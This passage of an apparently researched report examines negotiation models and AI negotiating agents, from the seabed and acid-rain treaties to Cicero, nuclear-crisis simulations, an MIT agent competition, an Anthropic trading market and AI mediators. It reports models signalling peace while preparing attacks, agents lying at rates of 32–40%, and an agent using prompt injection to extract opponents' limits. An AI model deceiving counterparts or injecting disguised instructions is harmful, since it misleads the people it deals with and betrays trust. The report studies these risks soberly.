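The payment terms survived the last three years of talks unchanged, but in 1982 the United States declined to sign the convention. The American government's long list of demands did not mention the payment terms, and Antrim regards this omission as a tribute to the deal. Van Nijen, Van Passel and Squires (2018), however, report that many developed countries objected to the payment regime, as well as to production limits and technology transfer. Both accounts may be right, because the American list did not represent the views of every other government or of the companies. GAO (1982), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that seabed investment had fallen markedly, mainly because the industry thought the draft treaty gave it too little protection.

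In 1994 a new agreement revised the seabed terms to bring in the industrialised countries. It replaced the detailed payment schedule with general principles, so the terms that the model had helped to settle never applied to a working mine. The Authority later hired another MIT group, the Materials Systems Laboratory, to compare ways of charging companies for the same nodules (*Development of an Economic Model*, 2022). According to Hong's *Mining Code Countdown* (2026), the Authority was still struggling to finish its mining rules in March 2026.

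The revision also failed to win over the treaty's American opponents. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* argues that the revision could not fix the convention's basic flaws, and objects to placing American companies under an international authority at all. No estimate of profits could resolve that objection. James Sebenius, the American official who first saw that the model could help the talks, had anticipated this problem in Sebenius (1982), *The computer as mediator*. The paper examines four such cases and concludes that models can help negotiators find joint gains and let opponents change position without appearing to give in, but may be irrelevant where basic values clash.

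It is hard to tell how much the model helped the payment talks, because governments on both sides also wanted the wider convention. Antrim, who had helped build the model, quotes a former American negotiator who credited "a mutual reeducation program" with breaking the deadlock, and the proposals did move closer together as the delegates used the model. The conference had set up two other groups on the seabed, one to decide who could mine and how, and the other to design the Authority's governing bodies. Neither had a comparable model, and their disputes outlasted the one over payments. This is consistent with the model having helped, but money is also easier to calculate and divide than control.

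### Acid rain with and without a model

European governments made one sulphur treaty without a shared model and another with one, which makes it easier to see what a model changes. In the first, signed in 1985, countries each promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did this without an integrated model, one that connects emissions, damage and costs. Lecture slides from MIT, which draw on 1998 interviews with delegates, say the 1985 talks involved little science and that some parties cited uncertainty to stall.

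A uniform cut is simple but wasteful, because a ton of sulphur does more harm in some places than in others. For the second treaty, negotiators started from critical loads. A critical load is the most acid pollution that a forest, lake or soil can receive without lasting harm. Thin soils over granite have low critical loads, while soils rich in lime can absorb far more.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), based near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, developed RAINS. For each country, the model estimated how much sulphur its power stations and factories would emit and what each further cut would cost. It then used weather data to estimate where the sulphur would land, compared the amounts with the critical loads, and searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target.

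In a hypothetical case, countries A and B each emit 100,000 tons of sulphur a year. The wind carries 40% of A's emissions and 10% of B's to the same forest. The forest receives 50,000 tons but can tolerate only 30,000. Cutting emissions costs $400 a ton in A and $200 a ton in B, but keeping a ton out of the forest costs $1,000 in A and $2,000 in B, because less of B's sulphur gets there. If both countries cut emissions by 40%, the forest receives 30,000 tons, and the cuts cost A $16 million and B $8 million, or $24 million in total. If A alone cuts its emissions by half, the forest gets the same protection for $20 million.

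The cheapest plan saves $4 million, but it raises A's bill and reduces B's to nothing, so A would probably refuse it. If B gave A $6 million, A would pay $14 million and B $6 million, and both would be better off than with equal cuts. An optimising model can find the cheapest plan, but the governments still have to agree on how to divide the savings.

Negotiators used the model extensively in this way for the 1994 protocol, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* says they adopted the model's cost-effectiveness approach as a guiding rationale. But governments chose the target themselves. Cutting pollution to the critical loads everywhere was not feasible, so they worked from a scenario that closed about 60% of the gap between actual pollution and those loads.

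The signed promises followed the model's approach of giving each country its own figure, but governments also bargained over deadlines. Germany promised to cut emissions by 87% from their 1980 level by 2005, while Britain had until 2010 to cut its own by 80%. The model could estimate how a later deadline would affect forests and budgets, but whether Britain deserved one was a political question.

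IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that negotiators could not have reached a later agreement on several pollutants without a model of this kind, but IIASA developed RAINS and is judging its own work. European governments agreed to limit sulphur in a 1985 treaty, before they had such a model, so RAINS probably did more to change the terms of a sulphur agreement than to make one possible. The MIT slides suggest that by 1994 critical loads had given delegates a common language, and that their arguments had moved from the basic facts to modelling methods.

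Control over the assumptions was also more evenly shared than in the seabed talks, because an international institute ran RAINS and governments could check the figures for their own countries. That practice continues with its successor, GAINS. The *Chairs report* (2026) from TFIAM, the treaty's task force on modelling, describes scenarios updated to take account of consultations with individual governments. A government can use such consultations to correct a mistake or to seek easier terms, and the modellers have to work out which it is doing.

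Neither model enforced compliance. Governments reported their own sulphur emissions, but a European monitoring programme that predated the 1994 protocol measured pollution in air and rain, which made large false reports hard to sustain. The protocol also created a committee to review whether countries complied. The seabed terms would have depended on honest company accounts and could not bind a state that stayed outside the convention. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025) records that many members of the Authority's council protested when the mining company TMC USA decided to seek permission under American law. The payment formula gave them no power over the company.

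### How an AI race differs

A shared model helps negotiators sort through packages, but this advantage, one of its main ones, is smaller in an AI race because fewer parties take part. Sorting through packages for 35 or 150 governments is far harder than for two leading developers. A small group also has fewer members whom both sides trust. In the seabed talks, Evensen, Koh and the church groups all helped the model gain acceptance. Two rival AI companies would have to find people outside the race to do the same.

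Secrecy is a more serious difference. MIT could estimate the cost of a mine from patents and the prices of oil equipment, and modellers can estimate much of a country's sulphur emissions from the fuel it burns. A useful model of an AI race would need data on how capable each developer's unreleased systems are and how much computing power each plans to use. Delegates trusted the MIT model largely because they could inspect and change its assumptions. Developers could not let each other inspect their most important figures without revealing how close the race was, and revealing that can make the race more dangerous. To avoid this, they would have to trust a model whose inputs they could only partly see.

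The facts would also change faster in an AI negotiation. MIT's 1978 report was still a sound basis for a deal in 1979, but an estimate of how far one AI developer trails another might be wrong within months. The seabed terms did not require anyone to predict profits correctly, because they specified what companies would pay at each level of profit. An AI agreement could similarly set stricter limits for each higher level of danger that tests reveal, although the developers would first have to agree on the tests.

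The hardest difference to deal with is that someone may win an AI race. A country that secretly burned dirtier coal would save some money, but it would not gain an insurmountable lead over its neighbours, who could respond once they measured the pollution. Koh's formula might still serve as a pattern for sharing the profits of advanced AI, with the winner's payments rising as it gained more. But a mining company had a reason to pay the Authority, which could give it a secure legal right to its site, while the winner of an AI race might have no such reason.

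## AI agents that bargain: results from games, markets and crisis simulations

The seabed and acid-rain models did calculations for negotiators, who still made the offers and decided what to accept. Since then, researchers have let AI delegates do the bargaining in board games, simulated crises and small markets. In some tests the delegates could break their word, while in others the organisers carried out or scored every deal exactly as agreed. The tests without enforcement come closer to an AI race, in which a developer could secretly break a pause.

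### Did Cicero win by talking?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War. They compete for supply centres, the regions of the map that count as points. The powers start fairly even, so a player needs allies to get ahead. Each turn, the players negotiate and then submit orders. A player who has promised to support an ally's attack can order something else, and the rules impose no penalty.

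In 2022 Meta published Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy in ordinary English. One part of the system planned a set of moves, and a language model then wrote messages to the other players to fit those moves. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Those scores don't show whether Cicero won by talking or by choosing better moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the two. The researchers first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers, but only three of the seven could send messages. In a third of the games, these three wrote ordinary English. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest, the researchers substituted random messages from old games. Meaningful messages made hardly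 any difference. Messages about moves, the most useful kind, gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres over random ones, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

The researchers then ran 24 games in which two to four people played against several copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Each person entered their planned moves before the talking began, so the researchers could see when a conversation changed someone's plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade each other, while Cicero succeeded in only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people. Cicero was much better than its opponents at tactics but worse at persuasion, so its wins are weak evidence that an AI delegate could bring rivals to an agreement.

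Cicero also had trouble earning trust, although it seems to have kept its promises more often than people did. The researchers' software flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real. Even so, people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the share for messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, labeling about 5% of their messages to it as deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge.

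This is discouraging for an assurance game, where each side must expect the other to keep the deal. An honest delegate could still fail to create that expectation, and its principal might face more cheating than a human negotiator would.

Communication can help agents more when they exchange precise offers. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes agents that used fixed protocols to agree on moves. They won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that chose moves in the same way but could not communicate. The negotiating agents differed from Cicero in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that two delegates might do better by exchanging structured proposals than by trying to persuade each other in English.

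### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

Cicero could play only Diplomacy, but researchers now test general-purpose language models in strategic games, and have found that models from different companies treat their opponents differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. A state that chose one of these models to negotiate for it would also be choosing how its negotiator responds to betrayal, perhaps without realising it.

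In the 2026 paper, Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, and a regime fighting for survival.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

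Models in the simulation could signal one thing and do another, which makes it relevant to safety agreements because a developer can also announce a pause and do something else in its data centres. Without being told to deceive, the models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, the conflict sped up. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but happened. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

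The models also behaved very differently under a deadline. In games against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant defeat. The samples are small, but they suggest that an AI delegate tested in practice talks without a deadline may behave differently on the last night of a summit.

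These games don't show that AI delegates cannot make peace. Every game ended with a winner, 86% of them by a knockout, so the models had little reason to look for an outcome that suited both sides. They exchanged signals and moves but did not draft an agreement together. People did not play the same games, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have done better. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but they were older models, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

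### Negotiations in which every deal holds

If deals are certain to hold, delegates only have to find terms. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on an MIT-led competition of this kind, in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. In the final round, they bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The contract and the job offer each involved several terms, so each side could give way on what mattered less to it. The organisers calculated points directly from the agreed terms, so no agent could gain by breaking a deal later.

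A language model rated the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). Warmer agents reached more deals. According to the paper's regression for the rental and job negotiations, an agent with a dominance of 50 would reach a deal about 59% of the time if its warmth was 10, and about 72% if it was 90.

The next table uses the same regressions to estimate the effect of an extra 80 points of warmth or dominance. When the agents reached a deal, each earned roughly 1,800 points on one measure, and the deal's joint value was about 4,300 on another.

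| | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of warmth on own points | +207 | −48 |
| Effect of warmth on joint value | +438 | no clear effect |
| Effect of dominance on own points | no clear effect | +33 |
| Effect of dominance on joint value | no clear effect | −9 |

Warm agents therefore did well by avoiding breakdowns, but got slightly worse terms when they agreed. Dominant agents won better terms mainly at the other side's expense. The joint value hardly varied between deals, so results depended mostly on whether the agents agreed at all. They failed to agree in about 31% of the rental and job negotiations. However, warmth and dominance together accounted for less than 1% of the differences in points.

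MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to win much. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, priorities and limits before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Human negotiators know they should prepare this way, but few have time to do it so often.

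Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", tricked its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent a message that looked like an official instruction, asking the opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message said the answers "will not be visible to me". When the opponent later proposed something worse than it had listed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. It was among the best at winning value for itself, but its opponents rated the experience very poorly.

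This trick is called prompt injection, and it would be far more serious in talks about an AI race. A state's delegate might know how far the state's developers trail the leader and the least the state would accept. A rival that extracted those facts could demand harsher terms or, if it learned that the race was close, cut its safety work to stay ahead. It could do either even if the talks then failed. The competition took place in early 2025 and newer models may be harder to trick, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) lists prompt injection as a danger for agents that trade on people's behalf.

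### Creating value or claiming it

Negotiation researchers distinguish between creating value, which increases the total gain from a deal, and claiming value, which means taking a larger share of that gain. Suppose developers A and B are negotiating over the length of a pause and the sharing of safety tests. Getting its way on the pause is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, while getting its way on the tests is worth 3 to A and 8 to B. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 5.5. If A decides the pause and B decides the tests, each gets 8. But a tough delegate might win the pause for A and still insist on a halfway compromise over the tests. A would then get 9.5 and B only 4, and the total would fall from 16 to 13.5.

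Advocates of AI negotiation hope that agents will find trades like the one that gives each side 8. Vaccaro and colleagues compared AI agents only with each other, so their results can't show whether agents find such trades more often than people do. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *PieArena*. They gave the same job-offer negotiation to 23 pairs of MBA students, who had just taken a negotiation course, and to pairs of AI agents in which the same model played both sides. They also tested agents with added software that prompted them to track what the other side wanted and to plan each round. The table shows the average joint gain for some of the models, on the paper's normalised scale.

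| | On its own | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Some AI agents create more joint value than trained people, at least in a case with a handful of terms and known payoffs. Others created significantly less than the students until they had the planning software. The test was favorable to AI agents in two ways. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, kept only those that could reliably complete a negotiation and walk away when no deal was possible, and tested 13 after some additions. In the job-offer test, each model bargained with a copy of itself, which may be easier than reaching agreement with a rival's model.

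Agents could reach good deals without being honest. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though xAI's models lied much less often. In a hiring negotiation, a lie about a candidate's other offers may cost the employer some money, but lying about the results of a dangerous-capability test could defeat the purpose of a safety agreement. If negotiators came to expect such lies, they would also have little reason to believe a truthful agent.

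### A market in which the losers did not notice

All of these negotiations used invented goods, but in December 2025 Anthropic set up a market with real ones. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. An agent for each employee, with a budget of $100, then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

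They were mostly satisfied, but the short interviews left gaps. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, because it had worked out his taste well but hadn't asked what he already had.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, in which no goods were exchanged. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead, and the employees did not know this.

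The stronger model, Opus, won better terms than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it, but only $38 when Haiku was. These price differences only moved money between buyers and sellers. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have created value that would otherwise have been lost, but others may have gone to Opus users instead of Haiku users.

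The employees who did worse did not seem to notice. Employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is close to what chance would produce.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often agents sold things or on the prices they got, whereas *Agentic markets* (2026) reports that the performance of AI agents depends strongly on how people prompt them and on the setting. The MIT competition also found effects of bargaining style, but they were small and took a very large number of negotiations to detect. Effects of that size could easily go undetected in a market with 69 people. The difference between the two models was large enough to detect there, which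 suggests that the choice of model matters more than telling a delegate to be tough.

The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending money Anthropic had given them, and had few reasons to cheat each other. Anthropic was also testing its own models. The price gaps could be smaller between two top models from different companies, or larger between agents whose owners had trained them specifically to win.

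### From chairs and snowboards to safety agreements

These negotiations differ from a safety agreement most importantly in what happens after the parties agree. A bike sale is over once the buyer pays and the seller hands over the bike, but developers who sign a six-month pause still have to keep to it for six months. In the earlier example of a race with lower risks, two competent delegates would find the joint slowdown immediately and would get full marks on a test like PieArena. Yet either developer would still gain by racing in secret. A self-executing contract could pay a fine from money the developers had set aside, but something would still have to detect the hidden training run.

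The MIT competition also left out repeated dealings, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, so its agents never had to bargain again with someone they had cheated or offended. Rival developers would meet again every time a model neared a limit or an inspector found something odd, and each meeting could renew trust or destroy it. Expecting to meet again could in principle make delegates more cooperative, but the competition did not test this.

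The MIT competition and PieArena also gave their agents, in effect, the value of each possible deal. Heads of government have no such list, and may disagree with their own advisers about how much a three-month lead matters or how likely a catastrophe is. A delegate given the wrong values could be very effective at securing a bad deal. The man with two snowboards lost a little money through this kind of mistake, but a state could lose much more if it learned too late that it had traded away its right to inspect a rival's data centres.

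Failed negotiations also do more harm in a race. An agent that fails to buy a chair scores nothing and moves on to the next negotiation. If talks over a pause fail, both developers may keep racing, which at the higher risks in the earlier example means a 45% chance of catastrophe. A 31% failure rate would be hard to accept, although human diplomats often fail too and can usually try again. In the MIT results, warmth raised the number of deals by far more than it worsened their terms, so a state that badly wanted a safety agreement should probably not tell its delegate to press the other side hard for better terms.

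These tests also didn't score how a deal affected people outside the talks. This matters little in the sale of a used bike, but more in a deal between AI companies. Two companies could collude, as Forethought warns, perhaps by agreeing to test their models less, and their agents would still score well.

The market results are most likely to carry over to the technical parts of an agreement that both sides already want. Two developers might need to settle how many days' notice to give before a large training run, which tests to share, how quickly to report an incident, and who pays for inspectors. Their staff could put rough values on each option, much as the organisers did in PieArena. AI delegates could then search for trades, and people could check the package before signing it. That would save time and might produce a better agreement. But the crisis simulations give no reason to think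 that AI delegates would persuade reluctant rivals to make an agreement.

### Would a weaker state use a delegate?

Nobody has tested how a government would react to facing a better AI negotiator than its own. But the price gaps in Anthropic's market suggest that a state with the weaker negotiator would have good reason to worry. The earlier example of an unequal race shows what could be at stake, since a joint slowdown there gave the leader, A, and the laggard, B, 24 extra points to share, or 12 each in an equal split.

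Now suppose A's delegate is much better and wins 90% of the gain. A gets 21.6 extra points and B gets 2.4, which corresponds to a slowdown that leaves A with a 94% chance of winning the race. B is still better off than if both had raced, so in theory it should accept. But B's gain is so small that if its analysts had undervalued racing by 3 points, the deal would be worse for B than racing. Even a small chance that A would cheat could wipe out the gain. With a gain of 12, B would still benefit after mistakes of that size. Even when unequal delegates reach an agreement, it can therefore be more fragile than one between equals.

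Jared Curhan, who helped run the MIT competition, points to another danger for weaker parties. He told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other treats it badly. In most of the competition, an agent could punish a bully by walking away. A state far behind in AI might have too much to lose by walking away, so the leading state would have less reason to instruct its delegate to be fair.

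Refusing to use AI might not protect the weaker state. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students, so human diplomats might do worse against a strong AI delegate than a modest AI delegate would. A small foreign ministry may also gain more from cheap analysis than a large one with hundreds of specialists. In PieArena, the planning software raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.106 and GPT-5's by only 0.010. But those scores measure the joint gain, so a weaker model that gets better at finding trades could still lose most of the benefit to a stronger opponent.

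A cautious state could keep the final decision for itself, which the employees in Anthropic's market could not do. It could then reject an obvious mistake, such as buying a duplicate snowboard, but it might not notice a poor price, since the employees who saw their results thought the weaker model's deals were as fair as the stronger model's. The state could better judge whether its model was good enough by testing it against the rival's model in practice cases with known payoffs. The rival might refuse to allow this, or might use a different model in the real talks.

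Alternatively, both sides could use the same model. This should remove most of the difference in skill, but each side would need to be sure that the other wasn't secretly using a better model or giving the shared one more time to plan. The weaker state would also have to trust the supplier, which might well be a company based in the stronger state. Anthropic gave some of its employees a weaker model without telling them, and their ratings of the deals showed no sign that they had noticed.

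## AI tools for diplomats and mediators

A state that doesn't trust an AI to negotiate for it can still use AI to prepare for talks, while its own diplomats bargain and decide. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, AI already plays a peripheral role in negotiations, modeling bargaining scenarios and forecasting outcomes. In one project, researchers used a language model to draft peace terms for Ukraine. In another, an AI system mediated between British citizens who disagreed about politics.

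### Draft peace terms for Ukraine

In early 2025 the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had a language model draft peace agreements between Russia and Ukraine. Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen describe the work in CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (2025). The researchers collected the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, along with 79 news articles about possible talks over Ukraine. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, making it less likely to invent things.

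The researchers first asked the model what peace agreements usually contain, then what the articles said about Ukraine, then what might block a deal. They then asked for three draft agreements. The most ambitious draft contained terms that Ukraine would probably dislike, so they asked for a fourth that suited Ukraine better.

| Draft | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Ceasefire and Russian withdrawal, with no security guarantees and no outside monitoring |
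| Moderate | Adds a buffer zone, monitoring and a non-aggression pact; Ukraine becomes neutral and regains only part of its lost land |
| Ambitious | Russia leaves all disputed territory and recognises Ukraine's borders; the two countries sign a mutual defence pact |
| Redrafted for Ukraine | Like the ambitious draft, but without the defence pact; Ukraine stays non-aligned and may later join NATO |

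The ambitious draft would make Ukraine an ally of Russia, which invaded it. The fourth draft keeps Ukraine out of alliances but preserves its option to join one, a contradiction that Reynolds and Jensen acknowledge. The minimal draft gives Russia no obvious reason to withdraw. The drafts also handled the territorial disputes inconsistently until the researchers changed their prompts.

The model did better at listing the issues for the talks. It identified territory, security guarantees and monitoring, which scholars of peace negotiations also consider central. But it gave little detail on how monitoring or verification would work, which a safety agreement between AI developers would need.

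CSIS also built a public simulator, described in *Strategic Headwinds*, that relies on human experts to judge what each party wants. The team used AI to help identify 20 possible terms in peace proposals published since January 2024. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then scored each term from 0 to 10 on how well it would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and on how willing each would be to compromise over it. A user combines terms into a draft, and the simulator shows whether any party's satisfaction falls below the level at which it would probably walk out. It can also highlight terms that might make the draft acceptable.

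The simulator is in effect searching for a bargaining range, but it relies on estimates of what each party would accept. Suppose it estimates Ukraine's satisfaction with a package at 5.5 and its walk-away level at 5. If Ukraine's real walk-away level is 6, the simulator will approve a deal that Ukraine would reject. The experts can't find the real level by asking, because a government has good reason to exaggerate how much it needs.

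*Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, from CSIS, compares President Trump's peace plan with scores from a survey of experts. The experts saw most promise in Western investment and in the use of Ukraine's gas pipelines. They scored Ukraine's satisfaction with a cap on the size of its army at almost zero. CSIS then had a language model answer the same survey. Like the experts, the model predicted that recognizing Russian control over occupied land would wreck a deal, but it rated sanctions relief less favorably and predicted more room for bargaining over NATO. The model's agreement with the experts adds little confirmation, since the model probably learned from much the same public commentary that the experts read and write.

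The same article attributes most failed peace deals to commitment problems and cites Russia's breach of the 2014 Minsk Protocol. The simulator's designers hope a deal will last if it keeps every party above its walk-away level. But a party can prefer a deal to no deal and still gain by breaking it, as in the lower-risk race described earlier.

CSIS invites negotiators to use the simulator, but in its accounts of the project it doesn't mention any negotiating party that has done so. The drafts and scores are therefore useful illustrations of a method, but nobody has shown that they helped anyone reach an agreement.

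### An AI mediator for citizens

The other project did measure results. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested an AI system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system acts as a caucus mediator, hearing from each person privately before proposing something to the whole group. Forethought's AI mediator would work in much the same way.

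In a typical session, five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short paragraph. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the group votes again. One question takes about 15 minutes.

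The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

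The AI did only modestly better than the human mediators, who were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. Revision helps, since participants preferred the AI's revised statements to its first attempts in roughly two-thirds of cases. The result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced diplomat. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, writing in seconds what took people several minutes.

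Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other, so a group of five split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. If the one dissenter joined the majority, the score would rise by 40 points. The average rise was about 8 points, equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

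Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge, so mediation made a difference. Using an AI as the mediator may not have mattered much. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The researchers analysed the texts and found that the system's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%. People's own views nevertheless shifted more often towards the majority than away from it.

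The researchers then repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 British people. On five of nine issues they found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The repeat was a useful check on the earlier samples, though the same team ran it.

### Why a shared statement is not a bargain

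Someone who endorses a paragraph about the voting age gives nothing up, but a developer that signs a six-month pause may lose customers and its place in the race. The developer will read the wording with those risks in mind. Citizens in an experiment also have little reason to misstate their opinions, while rivals in a negotiation often have reason to.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that when a system weighs how strongly people feel, they can gain influence by exaggerating, and that a system that uses only the order of their preferences is less open to this. But voting on rankings is of little use when there are just two voters with opposed interests. In the earlier example, one company would pause for at least $40 million worth of computing time, and the other would give up to $60 million. The first company would rank a draft that offers $55 million above one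 that offers $45 million, and the second would do the reverse. The vote would be a tie, and the mediator would still need another way to divide the gain.

In a larger group, the system can choose a statement that one member rejects, but a state that rejects a treaty stays out of it. Agreement on a statement can also be looser than agreement on terms. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A treaty that only recorded the parties' disagreement about the largest permissible training run would set no limit on the size of training runs.

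The Habermas Machine cannot check facts. If everyone in a group holds the same mistaken belief, the group statement may repeat it. For example, two developers who underestimated a danger could endorse a statement that the danger was small.

Tessler and colleagues suggest contract negotiation and conflict resolution as possible uses for their system, if people take part in good faith. Rivals in a race may not act in good faith, but people on the same side often do. A government could use such a system to settle a common position among its ministries before talks began, and a company could do the same with its managers and safety staff. A joint statement about the dangers of AI might also help rivals in an assurance game, by giving each some evidence that the other also fears a catastrophe. But a developer planning to race in secret would also be willing to sign it.

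Critics question the system even for its original purpose. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a machine that maximises agreement may undermine the kind of discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, what to maximise and how to combine opinions already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation because participants cannot talk to each other directly.

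*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a discussion. This criticism matters more for treaty talks than for a one-hour experiment, because delegates who meet for months learn whose word they can rely on. A system that keeps them apart would remove one of their few ways of learning this.

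### Trials and plans in diplomacy

Diplomats from nine African countries tried an AI tool in July 2025 at the United Nations climate campus in Bonn. Climate talks can cover more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents in a few days, and small delegations struggle to keep up. The tool helped the delegates draft questions, notice perspectives they had overlooked, and summarise their positions. They used it to prepare and to find common ground among themselves, which is closer to what the Habermas Machine does than to bargaining with an opponent.

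The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* describes a trial in which delegates used an AI tool to prepare for climate talks. It reports that 91% of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, empathy rose by 35%, and coordination time fell by 60%. But the people who run ComplexChaos, the start-up that helped lead the trial, wrote the article. The figures come from feedback after the sessions, and the article gives neither the number of participants nor a comparison with delegates who prepared in the usual way. We can reasonably conclude that the delegates liked the tool, but we don't know how much time it saved or whether it changed anything in the climate talks.

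The Belfer Center at Harvard is at an earlier stage with MOVE 37, a project to develop AI tools for diplomacy. Digital Watch Observatory's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes a panel in India in February 2026 where the team presented its plans. The tools would support research, analysis, strategy and the talks themselves, with functions such as live translation and a display that tracks each country's position. Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, told the panel that AI might have helped her by mapping countries' positions in the negotiations over UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments.

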